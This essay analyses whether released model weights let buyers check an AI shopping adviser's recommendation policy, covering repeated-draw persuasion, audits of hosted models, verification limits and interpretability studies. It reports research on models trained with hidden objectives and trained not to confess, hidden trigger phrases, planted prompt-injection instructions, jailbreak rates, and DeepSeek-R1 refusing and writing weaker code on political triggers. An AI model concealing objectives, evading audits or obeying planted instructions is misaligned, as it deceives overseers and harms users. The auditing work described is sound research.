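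A deployer can change the reporting policy without touching the weights, the prompt or the temperature. Suppose the released adviser has q = 3/7 because it answers at random when it sees a bad product. For each product, the seller draws two answers and shows "Buy" if either of them is "Buy". A bad product now avoids a recommendation only if both draws say "Skip", which has probability (4/7)² = 16/49. The website's q is therefore 33/49, or 0.67, and the posterior after a recommendation is

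0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 33/49) = 0.39.

A buyer who trusted the file would lose an average of 0.22 on each recommended product, but would leave if they knew about the second draw.

The seller could offset the extra draws by releasing a stricter model, as it could with partial commitment. If the released model's figure is q, the website's figure with k draws is 1 − (1 − q)^k. The last column of the table gives the q that brings the website's figure back to 3/7.

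| Draws per product | Website's q if the released q is 3/7 | Posterior after "Buy" | Released q that restores sales of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.11 |

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* constructs an equilibrium on this principle. The sender repeats one experiment as often as it can and shows only the most favourable outcome. The receiver doesn't know how many repetitions there were, but she knows how likely each number is and allows for it. The sender compensates by choosing an experiment whose good outcome is stronger evidence than the standard theory requires, and it still gets the payoff it would get if it could commit. In the shopping adviser example, if the seller stops after each draw with probability one half, and so draws twice on average, the same calculation gives a released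 q of 3/11, or about 0.27.

Two of the paper's assumptions are hard to apply to a website. One is that the number of draws has a known distribution. A company that runs a language model can draw a one-word answer thousands of times for very little money. If it draws until it gets a "Buy", any released q above 0 becomes a q of 1. Buyers who expected this would follow only a model that never recommends a bad product, and sales would be 0.3. Drawing at temperature 0 would remove most of the problem, since every draw should then give the same answer, but the seller also controls the temperature.

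The paper also assumes that the receiver can verify what the sender discloses, but a buyer can't verify a line of text on a website. Proving which model produced a message requires cryptography or trusted hardware. Even that would not by itself rule out the sender generating several answers and showing only one, because the discarded answers would come from the same model.

Discarding answers does less harm if buyers always see the first one. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, the sender (here, the seller) publicly runs one experiment and shows the result, then may privately run more and disclose only the results it likes. The paper calls a buyer's belief "credible" if the seller couldn't raise its payoff by proving that any one of the states she still considers possible is the true one. Both beliefs in the shopping example are credible, because after "Buy" she is already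 buying, and after "Skip" she knows the product is bad. Further tests can't help the seller, so it can still reach 0.6 in some equilibrium, whatever buyers think about its ability to run them.

It may not reach 0.6, however. If buyers put no upper limit on the number of hidden tests, there is another equilibrium in which they assume the worst about anything short of proof, so the seller reveals everything and sells 0.3.

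Giving the buyer more options can make the problem unavoidable. Suppose she can buy nothing, a trial pack worth 2 to the seller, or a full-size product worth 3. She wants the trial pack once she puts the probability of a good product at one third, and the full size once she puts it at two thirds. If a public test leaves that probability at one half, the seller has a reason to run another test that shows for certain whether the product is good, and to show her the result only if it is. She would then also learn something from not being shown a result. The paper proves that if the seller's best public test leaves her with a belief like this, between the thresholds, and she is unsure enough how many more tests the seller can run, the seller gets less than its commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

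### Hosted models and published files

Many people use open-weight models through companies that host them. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked whether hosted models match the published weights. They sampled completions from both, using the same prompts, and tested statistically whether the completions came from the same distribution. Of 31 services offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 failed the test.

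That result is now two years old, and it isn't an estimate of ρ. A host can fail because it stores the weights at lower precision to save money, adds a watermark, or fine-tunes the model. None of these changes amounts to recommending every product, and some might even lower q.

Small changes still matter to a seller that leaves no margin. In the earlier one-word example, the released adviser says "Buy" about a bad product with odds of 3 to 4, so q is 0.43. If lower precision raised the score of "Buy" by 0.1 relative to "Skip" for bad products, q would rise to 0.45. The posterior would fall to 0.49, and a buyer who knew this would stop buying. An equal shift the other way would lower q to 0.40 and leave her slightly better off.

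A host that wants to avoid detection can replace the model in only some of its replies, which is the case ρ describes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) examined this random substitution and other ways of evading an audit. It found that tests that use only the output text have trouble detecting subtle or adaptive changes. Tests that use the model's token probabilities are stronger, but hosts often don't provide those probabilities.

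Developers have their own reasons to check how other companies run their models. Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight Kimi models, released a "vendor verifier" in 2025 that compares how its model calls external tools on other companies' servers and on its own. Making the comparison public gives hosts a reason to serve the released weights properly. But a host could pass and still generate two shopping answers instead of one, because the verifier checks tool calls, not recommendations.

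An honest host can fail the simplest check, which is to run the downloaded model on the same input at temperature 0 and see whether the answer matches. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) that it sent one prompt to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. The completions were identical for the first 102 tokens and then began to diverge.

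Completions can differ because computers round each sum to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order on a server can depend on how many requests it handles together, which changes from moment to moment. When two tokens have almost equal scores, the tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the text. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that the number of requests no longer affected the result. All 1,000 completions were then identical, but generation was slower.

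For one-word shopping advice, this effect matters only when "Buy" and "Skip" are nearly tied, so it should barely change q. It mainly means that a single mismatch doesn't show that the host has changed anything. A single match is also weak evidence, since a website that recommends everything agrees with the file whenever the file's output is "Buy".

Testers can instead measure the website directly by asking it about products they know to be bad. Distinguishing a q of 3/7 from the 33/49 that results from two draws takes about 42 products, with a 5 percent chance of error each way. Distinguishing 3/7 from the 0.54 that results from ρ = 0.8 takes about 200. These figures assume that replies are independent and that the seller treats testers like everyone else. They don't depend on the weights being public. Testers can use the file to work out what the website's q should be, but they still have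 to question the website to check whether its q matches.

### A buyer who runs the model herself

If the buyer downloads the adviser and runs it on her own computer, the binding problem disappears, and ρ, as defined above, is 1. She knows that the answer came from the released file, how many times she sampled it, and which prompt and temperature she used.

However, she can only run the adviser on information she has. If the adviser's value comes from the seller's private records, such as return rates, the seller has to supply them and can choose what to supply. She can use the weights to find out how the adviser responds to a return rate of 4 percent, but not whether the true rate is 4 percent. Running the model herself works best when the adviser relies on public listings and reviews.

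Even then, the seller may lose sales. Suppose the adviser says "Buy" almost always for good products and with probability 3/7 for bad ones. A visitor to the website sees only the word, but a buyer who runs the model can also read the probability behind it and infer from a figure near 3/7 that the product is bad. She then buys only the good products, so her expected gain rises from 0 to 0.3 and sales fall from 0.6 to 0.3. The seller's policy in Bayesian persuasion depended on the buyer not seeing how the adviser arrived at its message.

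A seller that expects buyers to run the model would therefore avoid random answers. It could release an adviser that puts nearly all its probability on one answer for every listing, and that outputs "Buy" for three in seven bad products because their listings resemble those of good ones. The buyer would then learn no more from the probabilities than from the answer itself, and sales would stay at 0.6.

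## How much of a reporting policy can be read from the parameters

A buyer can run the adviser on a kettle's listing and see what it says about that kettle without understanding any of the parameters. She might also want a guarantee, for example that it never recommends a product with a return rate above 20 percent, whatever else is in the listing. Or she might want to know why it recommended the kettle, in case the answer depended on the seller's profit margin. Someone has to analyse the weights to establish either of these, because a guarantee covers listings that nobody has tried, and the reason for a recommendation lies in how the adviser gets from the listing to its answer.

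### Rice's theorem and finite inputs

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general method can answer any nontrivial question about what programs do, as opposed to what their text looks like. A question is trivial if it has the same answer for every program, so "Does this program ever print 'Buy'?" is nontrivial. For any program P, one can build an adviser that runs P and prints "Buy" once P finishes. A method that could determine whether this adviser ever prints "Buy" could also determine whether P ever finishes, and Alan Turing had already shown that no method can do that for every P.

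Rice's theorem applies to programs that might run forever. A language model with a limit on the length of its input and output always stops, and it has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle one could answer any question about its behavior by trying them all. The theorem therefore does not rule out reading a policy from the weights. But trying every input would take far too much computation in practice, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1000 possible inputs of 200 tokens.

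Results on particular architectures follow this pattern. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) examines whether any input makes a transformer encoder (a network in the same family as language models) accept. No algorithm can decide this for sufficiently expressive encoders with unlimited input. If input length is limited, an algorithm exists but can be very slow. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves that the general question is also undecidable for state space models, an alternative to transformers.

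*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows how slow such algorithms must be. The paper studies whether an idealised transformer accepts any input at all, and whether two such transformers accept the same inputs. A buyer would have to settle the second question to prove that a compressed copy of the adviser always gives the same advice as the original. Both questions are EXPSPACE-complete, which under standard assumptions means that every algorithm for them takes at least doubly exponential time in the worst case. However, the proof uses small transformers whose shortest accepted input is doubly exponentially long. Shopping listings are far shorter, so the result matters less for an adviser that reads a few thousand tokens. Even with short inputs, though, the arithmetic inside the network makes the analysis difficult.

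### A network small enough to check by hand

Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider an adviser with two inputs, x and y, which might be a product's star rating and its number of reviews, each scaled to run from −1 to 1. It has two units,

h₁ = ReLU(x + y) and h₂ = ReLU(x − y),

and it says "Buy" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 3. Does it ever say "Buy"?

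A quick way to check is to work out the range of each quantity in turn. Both x + y and x − y lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2, and their sum is at most 4. This estimate is too loose to settle the question, because h₁ reaches 2 only when y is 1 and h₂ reaches 2 only when y is −1, so they cannot both be 2 at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, use a similar two-input example to show that interval estimates don't account for how quantities depend on each other.

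The exact method considers separately which units are on, meaning that their input is positive.

| Units on | h₁ + h₂ | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2x | 2 |
| Only h₁ | x + y | 2 |
| Only h₂ | x − y | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The sum never exceeds 2, so this adviser outputs "Skip" for every input. With two units, showing this took four cases. Each further unit can double the number, so thirty units could require checking about a billion cases.

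Better methods skip many of these cases, but probably no method is fast for every network, because ReLU units can encode a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. Nobody knows a method that solves all such puzzles quickly. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when the example clause fails and 0 when it holds. The term ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) excludes fractions, since it is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A network that adds up such terms for every clause and variable outputs 0 for some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

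*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that was always fast would also quickly solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP.

The buyer's q is harder to compute because it depends on how many bad listings get a "Buy", not just on whether any do. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting the inputs for which a network breaks a rule is #P-complete. Computer scientists believe #P-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. The result applies only to exact counts, though, and a buyer could manage with an estimate.

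Hardness results describe the networks that are hardest to verify, and a seller that wants buyers to check its adviser can train one that is easy to verify. A seller that wants to prevent this can hide some behaviour on particular inputs, since cryptographic results show that finding it can be infeasible even for someone who has the weights.

### The networks that verification tools can handle

Modern verifiers combine the two methods used on the small network. They first compute bounds on the output, and where the bounds are too loose, they split the problem into cases and compute tighter bounds for each. With enough time, a verifier either proves the property or finds an input that violates it.

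An annual competition compares these tools on common hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and gives the sizes of the test networks. The table compares some of these sizes with that of Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025.

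| Network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 |
| Aircraft collision detection | 13,000 |
| Image classifiers of the transformer type | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| Image generators, some with transformer parts | 500,000 to 68 million |
| Largest image classifier | 138 million |
| Kimi K2 | about 1 trillion |

Kimi K2 is about 7,000 times as large as the biggest network in the competition and 13 million times as large as the transformer classifiers. These ratios understate the gap between Kimi K2 and what the tools can verify, because the organisers' list includes every network they set, whether or not a tool solved it. The transformer classifiers have only two or three layers because their designers kept them small so that verifiers might handle them. The tools must prove that a classifier's answer stays the same when each colour value in one picture changes by at most 1/255.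 A guarantee about every listing with a high return rate covers far more varied inputs. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports only a few works on verifying transformers.

Parameter count is also a crude measure of how hard a network is to analyze. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a network with over a billion weights in a single hidden layer by dividing it between two graphics processors. When they applied the same technique to a much smaller network with more layers, the bounds differed from the single-processor ones by as much as 792, because the method falls back on interval estimates, whose errors grow with depth. Bounds that loose would probably not show which of two words an adviser would choose. Another technique in the paper keeps the bounds unchanged but saves less memory.

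Even a successful proof may not apply exactly to the running program. Ladner and colleagues explain that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, so rounding in real software can change the answer in borderline cases.

The tools are improving, and AI may speed this up. The runner-up in 2026 was a verifier that two researchers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. But the tools still have far to go, because they would have to handle networks 7,000 times larger and answer harder questions about them. A seller that wants to offer a guarantee soon would do better to have a small network make the recommendation from a few numbers, such as price and return rate, and use a language model only to word it.

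### What features, probes and circuits recover

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's answers without proving anything about all inputs. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that tends to appear with a recognisable concept, such as complaints about leaks. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express the first one's activity as a combination of a few patterns. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from the internal activity, such as whether the product is bad. A circuit is a set of connected parts through which an input affects the answer.

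A feature might show a buyer that the adviser registers the return rate. A probe might separate good from bad products even among those the adviser recommends, and she would then learn more from the probe than from the adviser's message. But the network can contain information that its answer doesn't depend on. Only something like a circuit would show how the return rate leads to "Buy" or "Skip".

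In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how well such tools reveal a decision rule. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to follow hidden rules in three settings, including whether to buy a car. Each model read ten fields, such as price and colour, and answered yes or no by a rule that used one to four of them. The researchers also varied whether the model learned to explain its rule accurately, misleadingly, or not at all.

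An AI agent then saw ten of the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool, and had to predict the model's answers to other inputs. The table gives the percentage the agent predicted correctly.

| Extra information for the agent | No explanation trained | Accurate explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
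| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The only tools using the weights that helped reliably were gradients, which measure how much a small change in each field would move the answer, and relevance patching, which refines this idea. An accurate explanation from the model itself helped most, but an agent can't tell an accurate explanation from a misleading one just by reading it. A model's description of its own policy is another message, so the buyer has the same reasons to doubt it as to doubt "Buy".

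Zhong and colleagues also looked at why the other tools failed, and found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than chance at separating the fields the rule used from those it ignored. Such tools mostly detected which fields were present and what they contained. Gradients and relevance patching did much better at identifying the fields that affected the decision.

Knowing which fields matter still isn't enough to predict the answers. For rules that used four fields, relevance patching raised accuracy from 57.2 to 60.8 percent, although always guessing the more common answer could score up to 60 percent. An AI research agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 variations and improved on relevance patching by only one or two points. The models in the experiment were unusually simple, since each had one short rule and clearly labelled inputs.

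An accuracy of 80 percent is not much use to a buyer, because a reconstructed rule that is wrong about a fifth of the bad products can misstate q by up to 0.2, enough to confuse 0.4 with 0.6. The weights also helped less as the agent saw more answers. Relevance patching added about 10 points when the agent had only three answers and less as the number rose, and anyone who has downloaded the adviser can collect thousands of answers.

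### Audits with different levels of access

In other experiments, investigators try to find out what is wrong with a model without being told what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated it without knowing about this objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it, and the fourth, which could only send queries to the model, did not.

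This is the most striking evidence for deeper access, but it doesn't show how much the weights alone helped. The successful teams also had the training data, which an open-weight release usually leaves out, and only one team had neither the weights nor the data. The teams were also looking for an objective, not measuring how often the model gave a particular answer.

For a larger comparison, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, self-promotion or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

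The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tools, which do not examine the network's internals, had another AI model write many varied prompts and return all the answers. They raised the success rate to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. Tools that do examine the internals helped with some models, but their benefit depended heavily on the training method. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then had the simpler of two kinds of training against confession. The rate rose only from 33.5 to 34.4 percent on models that had learned from example conversations and then had the same training against confession. A seller could therefore choose a training method that makes its adviser harder to audit.

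Weights can still help an auditor who never looks inside them, because they let the auditor prompt the model in unusual ways. The most successful tool in AuditBench gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual markers that separate user from assistant. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do this, but a visitor using the model through a shopping website normally can't.

Conversation may reveal less about an adviser than about these models. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), audits without internal access succeeded more often on models that put their planted bias into words, with a correlation of 0.79. An adviser that only answers "Buy" or "Skip" never puts a bias into words. Even a successful audit of this kind would give the buyer a description such as "favours sponsored products", which fits a q of either 0.2 or 0.6.

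### Whether one number is easier to get than an explanation

An optimist can reply that the buyer needs only a rough estimate of q, not a description or an explanation. If the seller has left a wide margin by choosing q = 0.2, an estimate that is off by 0.2 still shows that the buyer can follow recommendations. An average over listings may also be easier to calculate than a guarantee about each one.

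The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, is trying to calculate such averages from the weights. Its researchers call the result a mechanistic estimate because it comes from reasoning about the network's structure instead of running it on examples. They generally expect that matching the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of computation will be easier than fully understanding the network.

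The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* contains a network with ten parameters that shows how this works. It reads two numbers and should point to the smaller one. The difference between its two output scores has the form

A × (first number) − B × (second number),

where A and B are positive and change between six regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four regions, checking which of A and B is larger is enough to show that the network always answers correctly. In the other two, A and B should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. This leaves a thin wedge of inputs on which the network is wrong, and the wedge covers 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or about 1 in 13,000. The researchers obtained this error rate from a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

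The method becomes difficult very quickly as networks grow. For a similar network with 32 parameters, the researchers roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and think they more or less understand how the network works. For one with 432 parameters, which only finds the second-largest of ten numbers, they worked out what several of the 16 internal units compute. But most of the other units are densely connected, and they couldn't use what they knew to estimate the network's accuracy well. They say that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

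Larger networks are manageable if their weights are random. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of untrained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. Its method tracks an approximate probability distribution through the layers, and in some cases it matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. The method relies on the randomness of the weights, which training destroys. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the Center on this problem, describes the extension to trained networks as "remarkably hard", and the contest uses untrained ones.

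Where mechanistic estimates work, their greatest advantage over sampling is with rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a network produces some output only when three independent conditions all hold. Sampling would take about 10^18 runs to estimate how often that happens. Someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition's frequency separately and multiply the three, which would take about 3 million runs.

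The buyer's q is not the probability of a rare event. If an adviser recommends two in five bad products, a few dozen runs will reveal the pattern, and by the earlier calculation, establishing a q of 0.41 takes about 1,900 runs. A mechanistic estimate would save her little testing, even if someone could produce one for a language model.

It would be more useful against a hidden exception. Suppose the adviser has a q of 0.41 but also recommends any product whose listing contains a certain phrase, which now occurs in one listing in a million. A tester who tries 1,900 listings has a 0.2 percent chance of finding it. While the phrase stays rare, it hardly affects q. But if the seller tells favoured suppliers about the phrase, they can add it to all their listings, and q for their products rises to 1.

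Calculating q for a real adviser would require solving several problems that *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) leaves open. The adviser is a trained network, its listings come from the world rather than from a known formula, and the seller may have chosen the weights to mislead. The paper suggests that dealing with trained or deliberately chosen networks will probably require access to the training process as well as the finished weights. To let buyers calculate q, a seller might therefore have to publish a record of how it trained the adviser, which open-weight releases rarely include.

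## How much can be learned by running the released model

Anyone with the file can question the adviser, but so can visitors to the seller's website. A release therefore helps a tester only by allowing things the website doesn't.

### What the file adds to a website

The file gives exact probabilities instead of single replies, which helps most with unlikely answers. Suppose the adviser says "Buy" about a certain faulty kettle one time in a thousand. A visitor would have to ask about 3,000 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing that answer, while the tester can read its probability, 0.001, from a single run.

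She can also run as many tests as her computing budget allows, and the seller can't see her questions or give testers better answers than customers. If she finds something odd, she can return to the same model a year later, whereas the website may have changed by the next day. She controls the whole input, including the system prompt and the opening words of the adviser's reply, so she can begin a reply with "The main drawback is" and see how the model continues.

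The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, tests open-weight releases by running them itself. For *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff downloaded the Chinese model's weights, ran them on their own servers with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check the set-up. They warn that Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

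Private tests made a large difference when CAISI evaluated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier. On a suite CAISI fixed in advance, which included unpublished tests, it performed like a US model released eight months earlier.

### From a reply to a posterior

Suppose a buyer asks the AI adviser on a seller's website about a kettle, and it replies, "A solid buy." She has the adviser's weights, prompt and settings, but its input also included the seller's private return records, so she can't rerun it on the same input. She can still work out how likely this reply would be if the kettle were good and how likely it would be if the kettle were bad.

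She writes two descriptions that differ only in the return rate, 4 percent for a good kettle and 25 percent for a bad one. She feeds each to the model together with the reply, and reads the probability of each token given everything before it. If the reply consists of tokens t₁ to t_k, its probability is

P(reply|s, x) = p(t₁|s, x) × p(t₂|s, x, t₁) × … × p(t_k|s, x, t₁, …, t_(k−1)),

where s is the system prompt and x the description. The last token is the marker that ends the reply. Without it she would be calculating the probability of every reply that begins with these words. The numbers in this table are invented.

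| Token | Probability, good description | Probability, bad description |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| "solid" | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| "buy." | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| End of reply | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Whole reply (product) | 0.144 | 0.036 |

The reply is four times as likely under the good description. With a prior of 0.3, her posterior is

(0.3 × 0.144) / (0.3 × 0.144 + 0.7 × 0.036) = 0.63,

so she should buy, provided that the two descriptions fairly represent good and bad kettles and that the website really used this model.

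She can learn more from this calculation than from the adviser's recommendation of the kettle alone. Suppose the adviser recommends every good product and 3/7 of bad ones, and varies its wording. A buyer who ignores the wording has a posterior of 0.50 after any recommendation. If "A solid buy." raises it to 0.63, the posterior after the other recommendations must average less than 0.50, here 0.48, and a buyer who treats them as one group would refuse them all. A seller at q = 3/7 therefore needs an adviser whose wording doesn't depend on quality, or it must lower q so that buyers who notice the wording still buy after the weaker recommendations.

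The method is fragile for real replies because they are longer. A reply of 60 tokens, each with probability one half, has a total probability of about 10^−18. The posterior depends only on the ratio of the reply's probabilities under the two descriptions, so the small total doesn't matter, but small differences between the descriptions multiply with each token. If each of the 60 tokens is just 5 percent more likely under one description, the whole reply is 19 times as likely, and the buyer's posterior rises from 0.3 to 0.89. The cause of the difference might be irrelevant to quality. For example, if her good description mentions stainless steel and her bad one doesn't, any reply that mentions steel will look like strong evidence of a good kettle.

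She could avoid this by asking only whether the reply recommends the kettle. She would then need the total probability of all texts that recommend it, and there are far too many to add up. In practice she would sample replies under each description and count the recommendations and refusals, so the earlier sample-size calculations for q apply.

### The description that the adviser saw

Descriptions vary among both good and bad kettles, so the correct likelihood under "bad" is an average over the descriptions of bad products, weighted by how common each one is. Suppose some sellers of bad kettles rewrite their listings and hide returns, so that the adviser treats those kettles exactly like good ones. The likelihood of "A solid buy." is then 0.144 for those kettles and 0.036 for the other bad ones.

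| Share of bad kettles with a disguised description | Likelihood under "bad" | Posterior after "A solid buy." |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.036 | 0.63 |
| 10 percent | 0.047 | 0.57 |
| 25 percent | 0.063 | 0.49 |
| 50 percent | 0.090 | 0.41 |

If about 24 percent or more of bad kettles have a disguise, she shouldn't buy. The file gives her every likelihood in the table but not the first column, which is a fact about the market.

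Other text in the input can matter as much as the description. In an example from *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had to fill in a missing piece of an image-reading program. The researchers kept the model, task and prompt fixed and varied which other parts of the program they showed it. With four of the selections, every run produced code that worked but that a malformed image could exploit. A fifth selection happened to include a safety check from a similar routine, and the model copied the check every time. Someone who knew the model and the request could not have predicted whether the code was safe without also knowing the selection. GPT-5.4 is a closed model, but a buyer with open weights has the same problem whenever the deployer adds material she can't see.

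Language is another such variable. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) tested the effects of language and setting separately by posing dangerous requests in English and Korean, with American or South Korean details. Both changed the models' safety behaviour, and their interaction varied considerably between models, so a tester can't measure the effect once and apply it to every release.

A tester who has the released model can at least vary one element at a time and hold everything else fixed. *The Language of Security* (2026) uses this design on open models, removing a single grammatical constituent from a coding request to see whether the security of the generated code changes. The method works only for elements the tester thinks to vary.

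### Inputs too rare to find by chance

Suppose the adviser misbehaves on a share p of inputs and a tester draws n inputs at random. The chance that she misses the behaviour altogether is

(1 − p)^n.

If p is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 tests will miss it 37 percent of the time, and she needs about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance of finding it. In general, she needs about 3/p tests. If she has run n tests and seen nothing, she can claim with 95 percent confidence only that p is below about 3/n.

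The formula also matters for fairly common behaviour when each test is expensive. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, ten attempts would produce no successes 35 percent of the time.

Exact probabilities help a tester find bad answers that are unlikely on every listing, but not those confined to a few listings. If the adviser has a one in a thousand chance of giving a bad answer on each listing, the tester sees that probability in the first run. If it always gives a bad answer on one listing in 10,000, the probabilities for the other 9,999 may look normal.

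The formula also assumes that her test inputs come from the same source as users' inputs. This assumption can fail badly. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) tested ten open-weight models on writing code. With harmless surrounding material, 2 to 5 percent of the results had weaknesses of at least medium severity. When an attacker planted insecure instructions in the surrounding code, 77 to 92 percent did, although the developer's request was still harmless. If 3 and 85 percent are typical rates, a tester who meets planted instructions once in a thousand inputs measures an overall rate of 3.1 percent, while users who meet them half the time get 44 percent.

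A seller's suppliers can do the same to a shopping adviser by putting instructions in their listings. To test for this, a tester needs to search for damaging inputs as an attacker would, rather than test at random. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in two ways. In the first test, none of 31 publicly known attacks took control of an agent running on the model. In the second, an automated system kept writing new attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the US closed ones. Anyone with the weights can run such a search without the developer noticing and blocking it, including an attacker, who may then use the result on the website.

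### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Ten months later, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported that the model wrote less secure code when its system prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, ran the full 671-billion-parameter model itself, so that filters on DeepSeek's app or paid service couldn't affect the results. It wrote 50 coding tasks and combined them with 121 versions of the system prompt, which told the model who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, though these details were irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike ran each combination five times, giving 30,250 answers. Another language model graded each answer for security,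 and agreed with a human grader on 91 percent of a sample of 85 answers.

With no added details, 19 percent of the answers were vulnerable. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 percent were. That is an increase of 43 percent, or 8 percentage points, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50 percent.

Each version of the prompt produced only 250 answers. If those were independent, chance would create a gap this wide about 3 percent of the time, so one would expect three or four such gaps among 120 comparisons with the baseline. Five answers to the same task also tend to resemble each other, which weakens the evidence further. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several details but doesn't explain how it allowed for the number of comparisons. The finding is more credible because the effects were strongest for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and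 the banned religious movement Falun Gong, as one would have predicted, and because a smaller model trained on R1's output showed much the same pattern.

The evidence for a second effect is stronger. R1 refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost never did. In some of these cases, R1 wrote a detailed plan for the task and then replied that it couldn't help. Because CrowdStrike was running the bare model, it could rule out an external filter and attribute the refusals to the weights, which a visitor to DeepSeek's website couldn't have done.

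CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI-written code is risky. That is a reason to want an independent check, which the public weights make possible. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, posted on the forum LessWrong, the researcher gersonkroiz tried two of the political details and a neutral control on 20 tasks, five times each, and found no noticeable difference. The researcher also found none in 282 samples from an established security benchmark that grades code with a fixed program instead of a language model.

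This attempt doesn't refute the original result. With 100 answers per group, a real rise from 19 to 27.2 percent would reach statistical significance less than a third of the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting that rise would take about 410 answers per group. The replication's tasks or grading also differed from CrowdStrike's in some important way, since 85 percent of its answers counted as vulnerable even without political details. A relative rise of 43 percent is impossible from that baseline because it would exceed 100 percent. According to the post, the failure may be due to the replication's approach, and CrowdStrike left out many design details.

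US government evaluations haven't settled the matter. In September 2025 CAISI reported on R1 and two other DeepSeek models. Agents built on the most secure of the three were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading US models. With a common jailbreak, that model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models. None of the report's key findings concerns political words and code. CAISI's later work on DeepSeek V4 Pro dealt with capability and cost. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers skill at cyberattacks.

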